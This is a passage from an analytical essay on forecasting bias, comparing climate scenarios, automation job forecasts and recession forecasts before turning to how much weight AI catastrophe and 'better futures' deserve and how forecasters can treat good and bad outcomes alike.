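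The most optimistic scenario, SSP1-1.9, was also wrong, because it had global emissions falling rapidly from 2020 and they did not. Its replacement allows 310 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100, up from about 110 billion, and warming peaks at around 1.8°C before falling back towards 1.5°C. Hausfather also finds that the risk of extreme warming has shrunk but remains. Under the medium scenario, there is about a 3% chance of 4°C of warming by 2100, and a 25% chance by 2150 if emissions continue.

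### The complaint that high warming gets too little study

Jehn, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Betting on the best case*, think climate research pays too little attention to high warming. They counted how often IPCC reports from 2013 to 2019 mentioned each temperature, and compared the counts with an estimate of how likely each amount of warming would be at a given concentration of carbon dioxide. At 700 parts per million, warming of 3°C or more had a probability of about two thirds but received just over 10% of the mentions. Warming of 6°C or more had a 10% probability and received less than 1% of the mentions. Over half of the mentions were of 1.5°C, the more ambitious goal of the 2015 Paris Agreement.

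The size of this gap depends on the assumed concentration, so the dispute about RCP8.5 matters here too. Jehn and colleagues say that governments' stated policies and plans would lead to about 550 parts per million. At that level, the mentions and the probabilities roughly overlap if a special report on 1.5°C that governments had requested is excluded. Jehn and colleagues still consider higher warming under-represented at 550 parts per million, but the striking figures come from the more pessimistic assumption of a higher concentration.

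In their follow-up, *Focus of the IPCC Assessment Reports Has Shifted to Lower Temperatures*, Jehn, Kemp and colleagues cover every report up to April 2022. The first four assessments mentioned temperatures above and below 2°C roughly equally. In the sixth, only 14% of the mentions were above 2°C, although existing policies then pointed to 2.5 to 2.9°C of warming.

When Jehn posted the two papers on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic replied that they had counted the wrong thing. The critic argued that studies of the effects of climate change mostly compare RCP8.5 with a low scenario, so they routinely examine more than 4°C of warming, and that mentions of 1.5°C and 2°C mainly reflect discussion of the Paris targets. Jehn answered that mentions of RCP8.5 had risen by only about 10% between the fifth and sixth assessments, a much smaller change than in the temperatures mentioned. Another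 commenter sensibly suggested counting how many of the low temperatures appear next to phrases like "Paris Agreement" or "well below".

Both sides may be right about what they counted. Policy discussion focuses on the targets at the low end of the warming range, while studies of damage focus on the worst case at the high end. Jehn said in the same exchange that he saw the research gap mainly between 2 and 3.5°C, which is where current policies lead. If so, researchers neglected the most likely outcome more than the worst one.

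Kemp and colleagues argue more broadly that climate catastrophe, which they define roughly as the loss of a quarter of the world's population along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, is "relatively under-studied and poorly understood". They blame the Paris targets, a scientific culture that tries to "err on the side of least drama", and the difficulty of the research. A disaster of that size would probably involve several failures that make one another worse, such as a cyclone destroying the power grid just before a deadly heatwave. They cite one estimate that the yearly chance of losing more than 10% of production in the four biggest maize-growing regions is 7% at 2°C of warming and 86% at 4°C. Forecasting whether such losses would lead to famine, migration and war is much harder.

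*Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated* (2022), a reply to *Climate Endgame*, agrees that people should study catastrophic climate scenarios but argues that scientists and the public already give them priority. Kemp, Xu and colleagues object in *Reply to Burgess et al* that counting how often researchers use high-emission scenarios is a poor way to measure research on catastrophe. That seems right, because a study of how fish stocks change under RCP8.5 uses an extreme scenario but isn't about the collapse of society. Researchers could run RCP8.5 ready-made, but they had no ready-made chain of events leading to collapse. AI safety research looked similarly imbalanced, with most work going to whatever people could already test.

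Severe outcomes seem to get more emphasis as climate science reaches a wider audience. Galiani and colleagues (2026), quoted in The Spectator Australia, compared the IPCC's technical summaries with its summaries for policymakers, and the policymaker summaries with newspaper coverage. At each step, the emphasis shifted towards the severe end of the evidence but stayed within the accepted ranges. Writers did this mainly by emphasising the larger numbers in a range, and hardly ever by choosing worst-case emissions scenarios. Ease of description probably doesn't explain the shift, because a sea-level rise of 80 centimetres is no easier to describe than one of 40. A taste for drama or a wish to warn people is a more likely explanation.

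### Jobs with names and jobs without

Job losses are easier to forecast than new kinds of jobs, because the jobs at risk already have names, wages and a known number of workers. A forecaster in 1940 could have worried about lift operators losing their jobs, but couldn't have counted future web design jobs as an offsetting gain. Web design depended on knowledge that nobody had yet, and Deutsch argues that such knowledge can't be predicted.

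Economists have had the same difficulty. Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) write in *New Frontiers* that research on automation has mostly treated the set of human tasks as "finite and static", which implies that machines leave people with less and less to do. Wladawsky-Berger (2024) gives the example of cash machines, which took over most of the routine handling of cash in banks. More of the staff then began to sell credit cards, mortgages and investments. Somebody who listed the tasks a cash machine could do would have foreseen the loss of cash handling but not the shift to sales.

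To measure what such lists leave out, Autor and colleagues collected eight decades of new job titles and linked them to US census records and patents. They found that most workers are now in job specialties that appeared after 1940. New kinds of work tend to appear when an invention makes an occupation's output more useful or when demand for that output grows, while automation slows their appearance. The study doesn't show that the people who lost the old jobs got the new ones.

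The best-known forecast of lost jobs is *The Future of Employment*, which appeared in 2013 and later in a journal (Frey and Osborne, 2016). Frey and Osborne estimated how likely it was that computers could take over each of 702 occupations. They looked at three things machines found hard: perceiving and handling objects, creative thinking and social skills. They classed about 47% of US employment as at high risk over perhaps a decade or two.

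Barack Obama's economic advisers and the Bank of England adopted the study's method, according to the New Statesman. People widely repeated the 47% figure, often as the share of jobs that would be lost rather than the share at risk. Even ITIF's *Oops* (2022), a rebuttal from an American technology think tank, describes the study as estimating that technology would probably eliminate 47% of jobs. As with RCP8.5, people mistook a statement about what could happen for a forecast of what would.

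The figure has done badly so far as a forecast of mass unemployment. The BCG Henderson Institute, part of a consulting firm, found that the US had 17 million more jobs a decade later. *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation*, an international study, found that employment grew in all 21 countries it covered, though unevenly within them. But growth in total employment can't refute a claim about which jobs are exposed, and two decades from 2013 won't have passed until 2033.

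A fairer test is whether the scores predicted which occupations would shrink. *Should we believe headlines*, an article by two economists in The Conversation, found that the scores explained US employment between 2013 and 2018 no better than an existing method. Employment in personal care, which had a high risk score, nearly doubled. A researcher at the US Bureau of Labor Statistics looked at 11 occupations at risk from AI over the decade to 2018, and *AI Hasn't Been So Bad for Jobs* reports that many such occupations had grown. But Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) found that employment in retail sales fell by 25% in a decade, probably because of technology, and saw several signs that the labour market had begun to change faster.

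### Does the old pattern hold for AI?

AI seems to have done little damage to total employment so far, but it may be hurting young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses monthly payroll records up to September 2025. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 16% relative to less exposed occupations, after adjusting for changes that affected whole firms. Employment of experienced workers in the exposed occupations held steady. The decline was concentrated in occupations where AI does the task itself rather than helping people do it.

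Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, had said that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates in June, July and August of that year compared with earlier summers, and no significant rise relative to older graduates or to young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but weren't looking for one didn't change the result. Fairlie and Wu did find some sign of higher unemployment in occupations that people can do remotely.

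These two studies can both be right. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop lowers employment in an exposed occupation without adding to unemployment. French data suggest another reason harm may not show up in the totals. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, reports that since late 2022 firms have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in the exposed occupations. But fewer contracts are also ending, and total employment at firms that use AI intensively doesn't differ significantly from employment at other firms.

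Jeffrey Dixon, a sociologist, commissioned a survey of 1,250 American workers in the summer of 2026. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) reports that about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, about 6% said they had got a job that didn't exist before AI, and 9% credited AI with a promotion. New jobs are evidently easy to name once somebody has one. But 3% is fewer than forty people, and nobody can report losing a job that an employer decided not to advertise. This harm is harder to describe than a layoff or a new occupation because the job has no name and no former holder. Someone who corrects for the old bias by assuming that lost jobs are always overcounted could miss it.

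*There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the signs of damage were growing but still smaller than one might expect. The old pattern therefore still holds for total employment, but it is a weaker guide to the next ten years. *New Frontiers* reports that automation has eroded demand for labour more strongly over the last four decades, while the inventions that raise demand have not become stronger. New occupations also kept people employed in the past because they needed human workers, and an AI that could learn a new occupation as fast as a person would remove that protection. In May 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI could wipe out about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, a deadline that falls in 2030.

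### The recessions that forecasters missed

Forecasters rarely predict recessions, even though recessions are easy to describe and widely feared. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018) compared growth forecasts with actual growth in 63 countries from 1992 to 2014. Those countries had 153 recessions in that period. By April of the year before each recession, the consensus of private-sector economists had predicted only five of them, or about 3%, according to BNN Bloomberg (2019).

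The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which publishes forecasts for nearly every country, did no better. Mother Jones quotes a count of 220 cases between 1999 and 2014 in which an economy grew one year and shrank the next. The IMF predicted none of these contractions in April of the year before they happened. Even in October of the year of the contraction, it recognised only about half.

Part of this failure comes from how economists publish forecasts. A growth forecast is normally one number, the forecaster's central estimate. A forecaster who sees a 30% chance of recession will usually still predict growth, and so could be counted as missing every recession without having ignored the risk. Recessions are also fairly uncommon. If the data cover all 63 countries in all 23 years, 153 recessions is about one for every ten country-years, so someone who always predicted growth would be right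 about 90% of the time.

The misses also weren't independent. Ahir and Loungani note in *There Will Be Growth in the Spring* that nearly 50 countries were in recession in 2009 alone. One failure to foresee the financial crisis may therefore account for a large share of the misses.

The late forecasts are harder to excuse. An and colleagues found that economists generally realised a recession year would be different and revised their forecasts faster than usual, but underestimated the fall in output by a wide margin until the year was almost over. By then they had months of bad news, which a central estimate should have reflected.

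*How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* reports that forecasters missed strong booms as well as recessions, so optimism alone doesn't explain their errors. They stayed close to normal growth and moved away from it slowly, whichever way the economy went. Private and official forecasts were also almost identical. This is some evidence against political pressure as the cause, since private economists have less reason than a government or an international body to avoid frightening investors, though they may simply copy the official numbers.

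Failing to forecast bad outcomes can do harm. *On the Macroeconomic Consequences of Over-Optimism* (Beaudry and Willems, 2018) found that recessions and budget problems were more likely in countries where earlier growth forecasts had been too optimistic. Presumably people and governments borrow more when they expect to be richer. A forecast that is too gloomy can instead improve outcomes if it leads people to prevent what it predicts. Some of the warming described in RCP8.5 may have been avoided partly for this reason, which makes it harder to say how wrong the warnings were.

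### Why the records differ

Ease of description can't explain these results by itself, because a recession is at least as easy to describe as a hot planet or a jobless economy.

Whether people overestimate a bad outcome depends largely on the form of the forecast. A central estimate of growth leaves out a recession that has a 30% chance of happening. A set of climate scenarios without probabilities includes the worst case, and readers decide for themselves how likely it is. Frey and Osborne's "The Future of Employment" scored occupations by their exposure to automation, but readers read the scores as predictions of layoffs. In each case people lost track of the probability, which hid the bad outcome in economics and exaggerated it in climate and employment.

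Economists also had a base rate. Most countries grow in most years, so economists could forecast growth by default, and perhaps did so too readily. Climate and employment forecasters had no such record for a century without climate policy or for computers that could do half of all jobs, and phrases like "business as usual" or "high risk" served as the default instead.

Fast feedback helped less than one might hope. Growth figures arrive within months, yet economists who missed the recessions of the 1990s kept missing recessions for another two decades. RCP8.5 describes the year 2100, but it also implied a path for coal use, and by 2020 critics could see that actual use had departed from it. A long-range forecast can therefore be shown to be wrong early if it includes intermediate predictions. The estimate that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation included no year-by-year path, which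 is one reason people still argue about it.

Even within one field, some incentives probably favor attention to bad outcomes and others discourage it. An economist who wrongly predicts a recession stands out more than one who misses a recession that most others also missed. Climate scientists who fear accusations of alarmism have a reason to play down extreme outcomes. But they also have a reason to study very hot scenarios, because the effects of warming are easier to distinguish from ordinary variation in the weather in those scenarios.

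AI catastrophe has no base rate, and many scenarios of it come without a probability, so readers could easily mistake a worst case for the expected one, as they did with the climate scenario RCP8.5. But an AI catastrophe would also be a sharp break from normal years, like a recession, and economists' forecasts stayed too close to normal. The experts who give probabilities for AI catastrophe may be making the same mistake, in which case they are underestimating both catastrophe and an AI boom.

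## When should catastrophes get more weight?

Even if experts knew the probability of an AI catastrophe, they would still have to decide how much attention it deserves. The usual starting point is expected loss, the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be. Permanence makes a bad outcome worse but not more likely, so it should raise only the estimate of how bad the outcome would be.

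People can easily confuse how likely a catastrophe is with how much weight it should get. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 1% chance but reports 3% as a precaution, because the loss would be permanent. If a government multiplies that 3% by the size of a permanent loss, it counts the permanence twice and its expected loss is three times too high. The forecaster should report 1% and let the government decide how cautious to be.

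### Keeping options open

One reason for caution is that nobody can learn from an absorbing loss. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a wilderness or preserve it. A society can build on preserved land later, but it can't restore the wilderness once it has built there. If people expect to learn more about what the wilderness is worth, preserving it has an extra value, even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks, because they can decide after they learn more.

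Here is an example with invented numbers. A dam in a valley is worth 10 if the government builds it now and 9 if it builds a year later. The untouched valley is worth either 18 or nothing, with equal chances, and a survey next year will show which. On average the valley is worth 9, so building now looks better. But a government that waits can keep the valley if it turns out to be valuable and build the dam if it doesn't, which is worth

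0.5 × 18 + 0.5 × 9 = 13.5.

Being able to learn more before deciding changes the better choice from building now to waiting, which is ahead by 3.5, even though the probability that the valley is valuable was 50% all along.

Traeger's *On option values in environmental and resource economics* (2014) separates the value of learning from the net value of waiting. In the example, learning is worth 4.5, because a government that waited without a survey would get only 9. Delay reduces the payoff by 1, so the net value of waiting is 3.5.

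The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, says this kind of option value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. A pause in AI development would therefore have option value only if somebody used the time to learn something useful, such as whether a safety method works. The OECD also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when somebody buys equipment that has only one use. Likewise, if AI would have cured a disease, deaths from that disease during a pause can't be undone. Irreversibility therefore isn't always a reason to delay, but it is an especially strong reason to avoid extinction, which removes every later choice.

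### Bostrom's rule

Nick Bostrom suggests that people acting for the general good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He calls this rule of thumb *maxipok*. Anyone who follows it can mostly ignore the difference between a mediocre future and a wonderful one.

Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from the research organisation that published MacAskill's *Better Futures* series, argues against the rule with an example. Terrorists could soon use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1%. A strong world government would reduce it to zero. But it would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, which would lower the value of the whole future by 5%. If a future without the world government is worth 1, the expected values are

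- without it, 0.99 × 1 = 0.99;
- with it, 1 × 0.95 = 0.95.

The world government adds 0.01 in value by preventing extinction and subtracts 0.05 by making the future worse. Under Maxipok, it is still the recommended choice, because the rule includes only the gain.

Bostrom answers that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely scenarios "fall relatively sharply into two distinct categories", very good and very bad. If nearly every future that avoids catastrophe is about equally good, there is no 5% to lose. He thinks many good-enough civilisations would gradually approach the best path.

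Forethought replies that a permanent dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid learning it. Different groups could also divide up the resources of space and use them well or badly, so the total value could fall anywhere between the extremes. These are good reasons to doubt that futures come in only two kinds. It is easier to ask whether a catastrophe will happen than how good the future will be, but that isn't evidence that the future must be at one extreme or the other.

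Extinction may not be the only permanent outcome, which weakens the defense that the rule is justified because empires fall, values change, and only catastrophe lasts. Forethought thinks a near-permanent lock-in of values or institutions is at least as likely this century as extinction. Besides the lasting AI-run institutions discussed earlier, whoever first settles a star system might be able to hold it against much stronger attackers. If so, a mediocre future can be permanent too, and it then deserves extra weight for the same reason extinction does, in proportion to how much would be lost.

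### Disasters with no known limit

Another reason to give catastrophes more weight, according to the economist Martin Weitzman, is that nobody knows how likely the worst ones are. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) uses global warming as its main example, but lists "runaway computer systems" among the other disasters to which the argument might apply.

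Past data are a fairly good guide to ordinary outcomes but a poor guide to extreme ones, which rarely appear in a short record. A forecaster who accounts for this has to assign more probability to extreme outcomes. The result is a *fat tail*, in which probability shrinks slowly as outcomes become more extreme. Each further loss also hurts more, because people have less left. If the harm grows fast enough compared with how fast the probability shrinks, the expected harm is infinite, a result Weitzman called the dismal theorem.

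To get a finite answer, an analyst has to put a limit on how bad the end of civilisation would be, and the answer depends heavily on that limit. In one of Weitzman's examples, avoiding a 0.5% chance of a life-ending catastrophe is worth giving up about 83% of consumption.

William Nordhaus, another economist who studied climate change, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, used a simpler version to show when it holds. Let *c* be how much people have to consume. An extra unit is worth *c*<sup>−α</sup> to them, where a higher α means a stronger dislike of risk. Near zero, the probability density of *c* is proportional to *c*<sup>*k*</sup>, and a smaller *k* means a fatter tail. Multiplying the two gives *c*<sup>*k*−α</sup>, and the sum of this all the way down to *c* = 0 is finite only if

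α < *k* + 1.

If α is 2, for instance, the sum is finite when *k* is 3 but infinite when *k* is 0.5. The theorem therefore holds only if the tail is very fat, or if it is fat and people dislike risk very strongly.

Assuming infinite harm also has absurd consequences. Suppose an asteroid might destroy the world and deflecting it would cost $10 trillion. Nordhaus points out that under Weitzman's assumptions, people should pay however tiny the chance of a collision. Real societies accept a tiny risk of ruin when removing it would be extremely expensive.

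Nordhaus then checked how fat the tail was in economic data from 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. Output fell by more than half in about 1.1% of cases. Larger falls became rarer quickly enough that the theorem would apply only if α were at least about 4, which is higher than people normally show. Nordhaus also used ice-core records to argue that doubling carbon dioxide could not cause more than about 12°C of warming, which would cut off the climate tail.

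This evidence is much less reassuring about AI. None of those countries died out, and losses among the few that lost more than 70% of their output had a fatter tail than the rest. AI also has no ancient record like the ice cores used to study climate, so nobody can use the distant past to limit how bad it could get. Nordhaus found no "loaded gun" in the climate data, but he listed "robotic enslavement" among the possibilities that make extreme outcomes worth careful attention.

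Nordhaus also suggests checking whether the best policy keeps changing as planners consider rarer disasters. A city deciding how far from an earthquake fault to ban building might plan for the worst earthquake in 100 years, then in 1,000, then in 10,000. If the safe distance soon stops growing, the city can ignore anything rarer. If it never stops growing, there is no best policy. People planning for AI could test their precautions the same way, by adding less and less likely disasters. They should leave out disasters that no precaution could affect, just as a city can't plan for an asteroid nobody can deflect.

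Weitzman (2011) told his critics that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the technical details. The basic ideas survive Nordhaus's reply fairly well. Analysts shouldn't set a small probability to zero because they don't know its value, and if they leave out the worst outcomes, they should explain why those outcomes don't matter. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Once In A Centillion Years*, Nordhaus expects people to learn about the climate in time to avoid the worst outcomes. Weitzman was less sure, because the climate takes centuries to respond fully. An AI that seized control within days would leave even less time to learn.

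Weitzman's argument is consistent with the rule that permanence never raises a probability, because the extra probability it puts on disasters comes from ignorance. Ignorance about AI makes extremely good outcomes more likely too. Extremely bad outcomes get more weight because of how people value them. With α at 2, losing half of what they have hurts people as much as unlimited wealth would help them, so they would turn down a coin toss between that loss and a gain of any size.

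### Survival times flourishing

William MacAskill's case for good futures doesn't let value level off like this. MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, measures each future as a percentage of the best feasible one, so that going from 50% to 60% matters as much as going from 0% to 10%. He then splits the expected value of the future into two factors:

value = survival × flourishing.

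Survival is the chance of getting through this century without becoming locked into a future worth almost nothing. Extinction counts as a failure to survive, and so does a takeover by AI whose own future would be worthless. Flourishing is how good the future will be on average if humanity survives.

In MacAskill's illustration, survival is 80% and flourishing is 10%, so the future is worth 80% × 10% = 8% of the best one. Removing every risk to survival would raise that to 10%. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* points out that raising flourishing from 10% to just 12.5% would do as much good, because 80% × 12.5% is also 10%. Raising flourishing to 100% would add 72 percentage points, 36 times the 2 points gained by removing every risk to survival.

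With survival *S* and flourishing *F*, that ratio is *S*(1 − *F*) / (*F*(1 − *S*)). Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) gives a range of estimates:

| Survival | Flourishing | Gain from perfect flourishing, compared with perfect survival |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 1.9 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

The low figures for flourishing rest on the argument in *No Easy Eutopia* that a single flaw could spoil most of a future's value. They are also unstable. According to Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, MacAskill once estimated flourishing at below 1%, later raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and then settled on 5% to 10%. If survival is 80%, raising flourishing from 1% to 10% reduces the ratio from 396 to 36.

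MacAskill also thinks flourishing is more neglected than survival, because nearly everybody wants to survive. The US government values preventing one death at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans would together pay more than $1 trillion to remove a 0.1-percentage-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Few people care nearly as much about whether their descendants will make a moral mistake a thousand years from now.

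Failures of flourishing are also harder to notice. A future could be wonderful by today's standards and still achieve only a small part of what was possible. Forethought suggests that people asked to imagine utopia might describe a society like ours without its worst faults and with plenty of what we already want. If they got that society, they would have no obvious reason to complain about what it lacked. So people may well overlook losses they can't easily describe. But people want to stay alive, so they would pay attention to extinction even if it took a page to explain. The difficulty of describing flourishing therefore can't fully explain why it is neglected.

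MacAskill says the weak point is tractability, or how much difference extra work would make. Forethought gives several reasons for pessimism. A single country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, and a single company can pay for alignment research, but rules for dividing up space or for the rights of digital minds would need many governments to agree. Some people would also oppose such rules out of self-interest. Many of these problems will arise only after AI has changed a great deal, so early work may turn out irrelevant.

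On the other hand, work on AI takeover looked hopeless a decade ago and became practical after people founded organisations and worked out what to study. Forethought's rough guess is that flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, so these differences roughly cancel. MacAskill concludes only that flourishing and survival deserve roughly similar priority.

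### Objections to the model

Some critics think survival is much less likely than MacAskill's example assumes, but his argument can hold even if they are right. The two problems are equally large when the chance of survival equals the figure for flourishing, so with flourishing at 10%, the risk to survival would have to exceed 90% for survival to be the bigger problem. MacAskill accepts that the argument fails for people who consider catastrophe nearly certain.

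The claim about neglect is easier to attack. MacAskill reasons that because people badly want to live, the risk can be high only if there is a major failure of rationality. Commenting on MacAskill's Effective Altruism Forum post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that such failures are normal whenever a problem requires foresight. Another commenter, David Mathers, added that the risk could be high without much irrationality. A company may expect that if it doesn't build dangerous AI, a competitor will. So everyone can want to survive and still do too little to reduce the risk, as with overfishing.

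Another dispute is about which kind of world is more likely to need saving. Forethought imagines that the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and flourishing at 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and flourishing at 1%. If someone's work prevents a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that the world was badly run. The future they saved is then worth only 1.9% on average, about a fifth of the 10% average across the two worlds.

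The forum commenter Larks objected that competition between companies and countries may cause both the danger and much of what makes life good. If so, a world that narrowly escapes catastrophe could be better than average. MacAskill answered that competition has worked well in the past but may matter less after advanced AI. The example with two worlds depends on the assumption that dangerous worlds also tend to be badly governed, which neither side has tested.

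It is also hard to find actions that reliably improve flourishing. Ben West, also in the forum discussion, gave the example of rights for digital minds. Rights might protect these minds from harm, but the minds could soon outnumber humans and take power from them. Brobin (2026), in *Summary of William MacAskill's “Better Futures”*, finds no argument in the fourth essay of MacAskill's series for its claim that some events this century will predictably affect how good the far future is. The fifth essay suggests actions, such as delaying the use of resources in space, but Brobin says MacAskill presents them as ideas that could be wrong. Preventing extinction has a clearer aim, although it helps only if the future that follows is worth having.

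The most basic objection is that nobody can work on survival and flourishing separately, because solving alignment would perhaps largely settle both. If researchers can make advanced AI do what people intend, the people in charge of it will probably want others to flourish too, given enough time to think about it. If researchers fail, everybody dies. If this is right, multiplying survival by flourishing is still valid, but 10% is too low for flourishing. With survival at 80% and flourishing at 90% once humanity survives, perfect survival would add 18 percentage points and perfect flourishing only 8, so survival should come first.

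This is again Bostrom's picture of two kinds of future, in which alignment determines which one we get. Whether it is right depends on what happens after alignment succeeds. An AI that reliably obeys its owner would obey a dictator as reliably as a parliament, so solving the technical problem doesn't settle who gives the orders or what they want. Some work, such as preventing one person from using AI to seize power, does seem likely to help with both factors.

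### A test for attention

To tell whether the attention an outcome gets is justified or just comes from its simple story, we can ask whether it would get as much attention if it were equally bad and equally likely but harder to describe.

A 1% chance of human extinction can be compared with a 1% chance that computer minds gradually replace everyone. These minds would talk and work as people do but feel nothing. Someone who believes that only conscious experience has value should think the two final states equally bad. Both are permanent, so the arguments about learning and keeping options open apply to both. But the second outcome takes much longer to explain, and nobody could confirm it without a reliable test for consciousness.

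Suppose a foundation spends $100 million on the first risk and $1 million on the second. It may have good reasons. Extinction could come sooner, researchers may know better how to prevent it, and a sudden catastrophe would kill people who are alive now. If those reasons justify only a tenfold difference, the rest is plausibly because extinction is easier to describe, and the foundation should consider moving some of the money to the second risk.

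The test also applies to good outcomes. "AI will cure cancer" states one in four words. A government that spends most of its AI research budget on that goal should ask whether it would spend as much on an equally valuable and equally likely benefit that takes a page to define, such as far fewer people being lonely.

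## How can forecasters correct for the difference?

However much weight a government gives to catastrophe, it needs a probability that doesn't depend on how easy the outcome is to describe. Forecasters can get closer to one by treating good and bad outcomes alike:

1. List good, bad and mixed outcomes that together cover everything that could happen.
2. Split each of them to the same depth.
3. Use the same type of question and the same date for all of them.
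4. Replace vague good outcomes with measurable ones.
5. Start from base rates.
6. Write the best case for the opposite outcome.

Nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on forecasts about AI. The evidence for the separate steps comes mostly from other subjects, and some of it is weak.

### Cover everything and split it evenly

People who are asked only about catastrophe don't have to say what else might happen. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, respondents gave extinction or disempowerment a higher mean probability in a separate question than they gave "extremely bad" outcomes as one of five options. The questions also differed in other ways, so this is only weak evidence that listing every outcome changes people's estimates.

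Forecasters could divide outcomes for 2100 into catastrophe, a good outcome that meets stated measures, and a mixed category for everything else. The mixed category needs as much thought as the others. It includes a world much like today's, a rich world without political freedom, and a terrible world that people could still recover from. Forecasters tend to give leftover categories too little probability, as people did with "all other problems" in the list of reasons a car might not start.

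People usually give an outcome a higher total probability when its parts are named, as support theory predicts, so a forecaster who splits only catastrophe into parts will probably inflate its probability. The number of categories also matters, because people lean towards giving each category an equal probability. *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* found this bias in five studies. It probably occurs because people start from equal shares and adjust too little. Knowing more about the subject reduced the bias, but even top experts in decision analysis showed it.

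In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) repeated some older experiments on this with 603 Americans. One group estimated the chance that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. Another estimated the chance that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday, which suggests seven. The median was about 24% with the first wording and 15% with the second. A similar change lowered the median estimate of a job applicant's chance of an offer from 70% to 50%. But the effects were mostly smaller than in the originals. A question about share prices showed no reliable difference, and neither did people's choices between a sure payment and a bet.

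*Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models a stated probability as a weighted mix of the evidence for an event and a prior belief. A simple version with invented numbers shows what even splitting can do. Suppose a forecaster really believes that catastrophe has a 5% chance, but every answer moves a tenth of the way towards equal shares. With three categories on the list, catastrophe gets

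0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 1/3 ≈ 7.8%.

If the forecaster splits catastrophe into four parts and leaves the other two categories whole, catastrophe makes up four of the six entries and gets

0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 4/6 ≈ 11.2%.

Splitting the other two categories into four parts each brings it back to 7.8%, not to 5%. Splitting all three categories equally removes the advantage a longer list gives one of them, but estimates are still pulled towards equal shares for good, bad and mixed outcomes.

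### Ask about the same date, and about things people can measure

For an absorbing outcome such as extinction, "ever by" and "true on" questions have the same answer. Forecasters can therefore ask whether humanity will be extinct at the end of 2100 and compare the answer fairly with a forecast of how people will be living on that date. For a disaster that survivors could recover from, forecasters should answer both types of question, and do the same for the good outcome. Arithmetic alone justifies this step, so no experiment is needed.

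A good outcome also needs a measure before anybody can forecast it. These are possible questions about 2100, with thresholds that are only examples:

| Vague outcome | Measurable question | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| People are healthy | Can a newborn expect at least 80 years in full health, as a world average? | Whether people enjoy those years |
| Nobody is destitute | Do fewer than 1% of people live below the World Bank's 2026 line for extreme poverty, adjusted for inflation? | Whether people depend on somebody who could cut them off |
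| People are free | Do at least half of the world's people live in countries that Freedom House, which grades political rights, rates "Free"? | Control by companies or AI systems |

A panel could count the future as good if all three answers are yes and there has been no catastrophe. This is a narrower claim than "AI makes life much better", and the right-hand column shows why people might still reject such a future. But the panel can state this claim exactly, and it can also forecast the answers to the same questions for 2030 and check its accuracy then.

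Thresholds are easy to manipulate. Someone who wants good futures to look unlikely can ask about 100 healthy years instead of 80, so a panel should forecast several thresholds and publish all the results. The questions also leave open whether AI caused the improvement. Forecasters can avoid arguing about that by answering each question twice, once assuming rapid AI progress and once assuming slow progress, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel did for life expectancy.

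Forecasters can include measures of welfare in long-range questions about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a thousand-year question on which concerned experts and sceptics came close to agreeing. Its bad outcomes included very low self-reported well-being. A matching question about very high well-being would have been no harder to write, and would have shown whether the two groups also agree about good futures.

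### Start from base rates

A base rate gives the forecaster a starting point that doesn't come from a story. In *Developing expert political judgment*, Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) tested a training module in four years of forecasting tournaments on world politics. Its checklist began with finding comparable past cases. The training took less than an hour and improved accuracy by 6 to 11%. But it taught several techniques at once, and Chang and colleagues left it to later research to find out which ones helped.

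The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity also supports simple starting points. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Individual experts and superforecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Even the median of all forecasts, which was much more accurate than a typical individual's, did not beat extending the trend.

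A rule of predicting "no change" did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. The same rule would give human extinction a probability of zero every year, and would be wrong only in the year it happened.

AI progress itself departed from past trends. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the results that occurred on four measures of AI progress, and experts had given 24.6%. Superforecasters gave only a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that July. Base rates therefore work best for outcomes with a long record, such as healthy life expectancy, and are a poor guide to how fast AI will change those outcomes.

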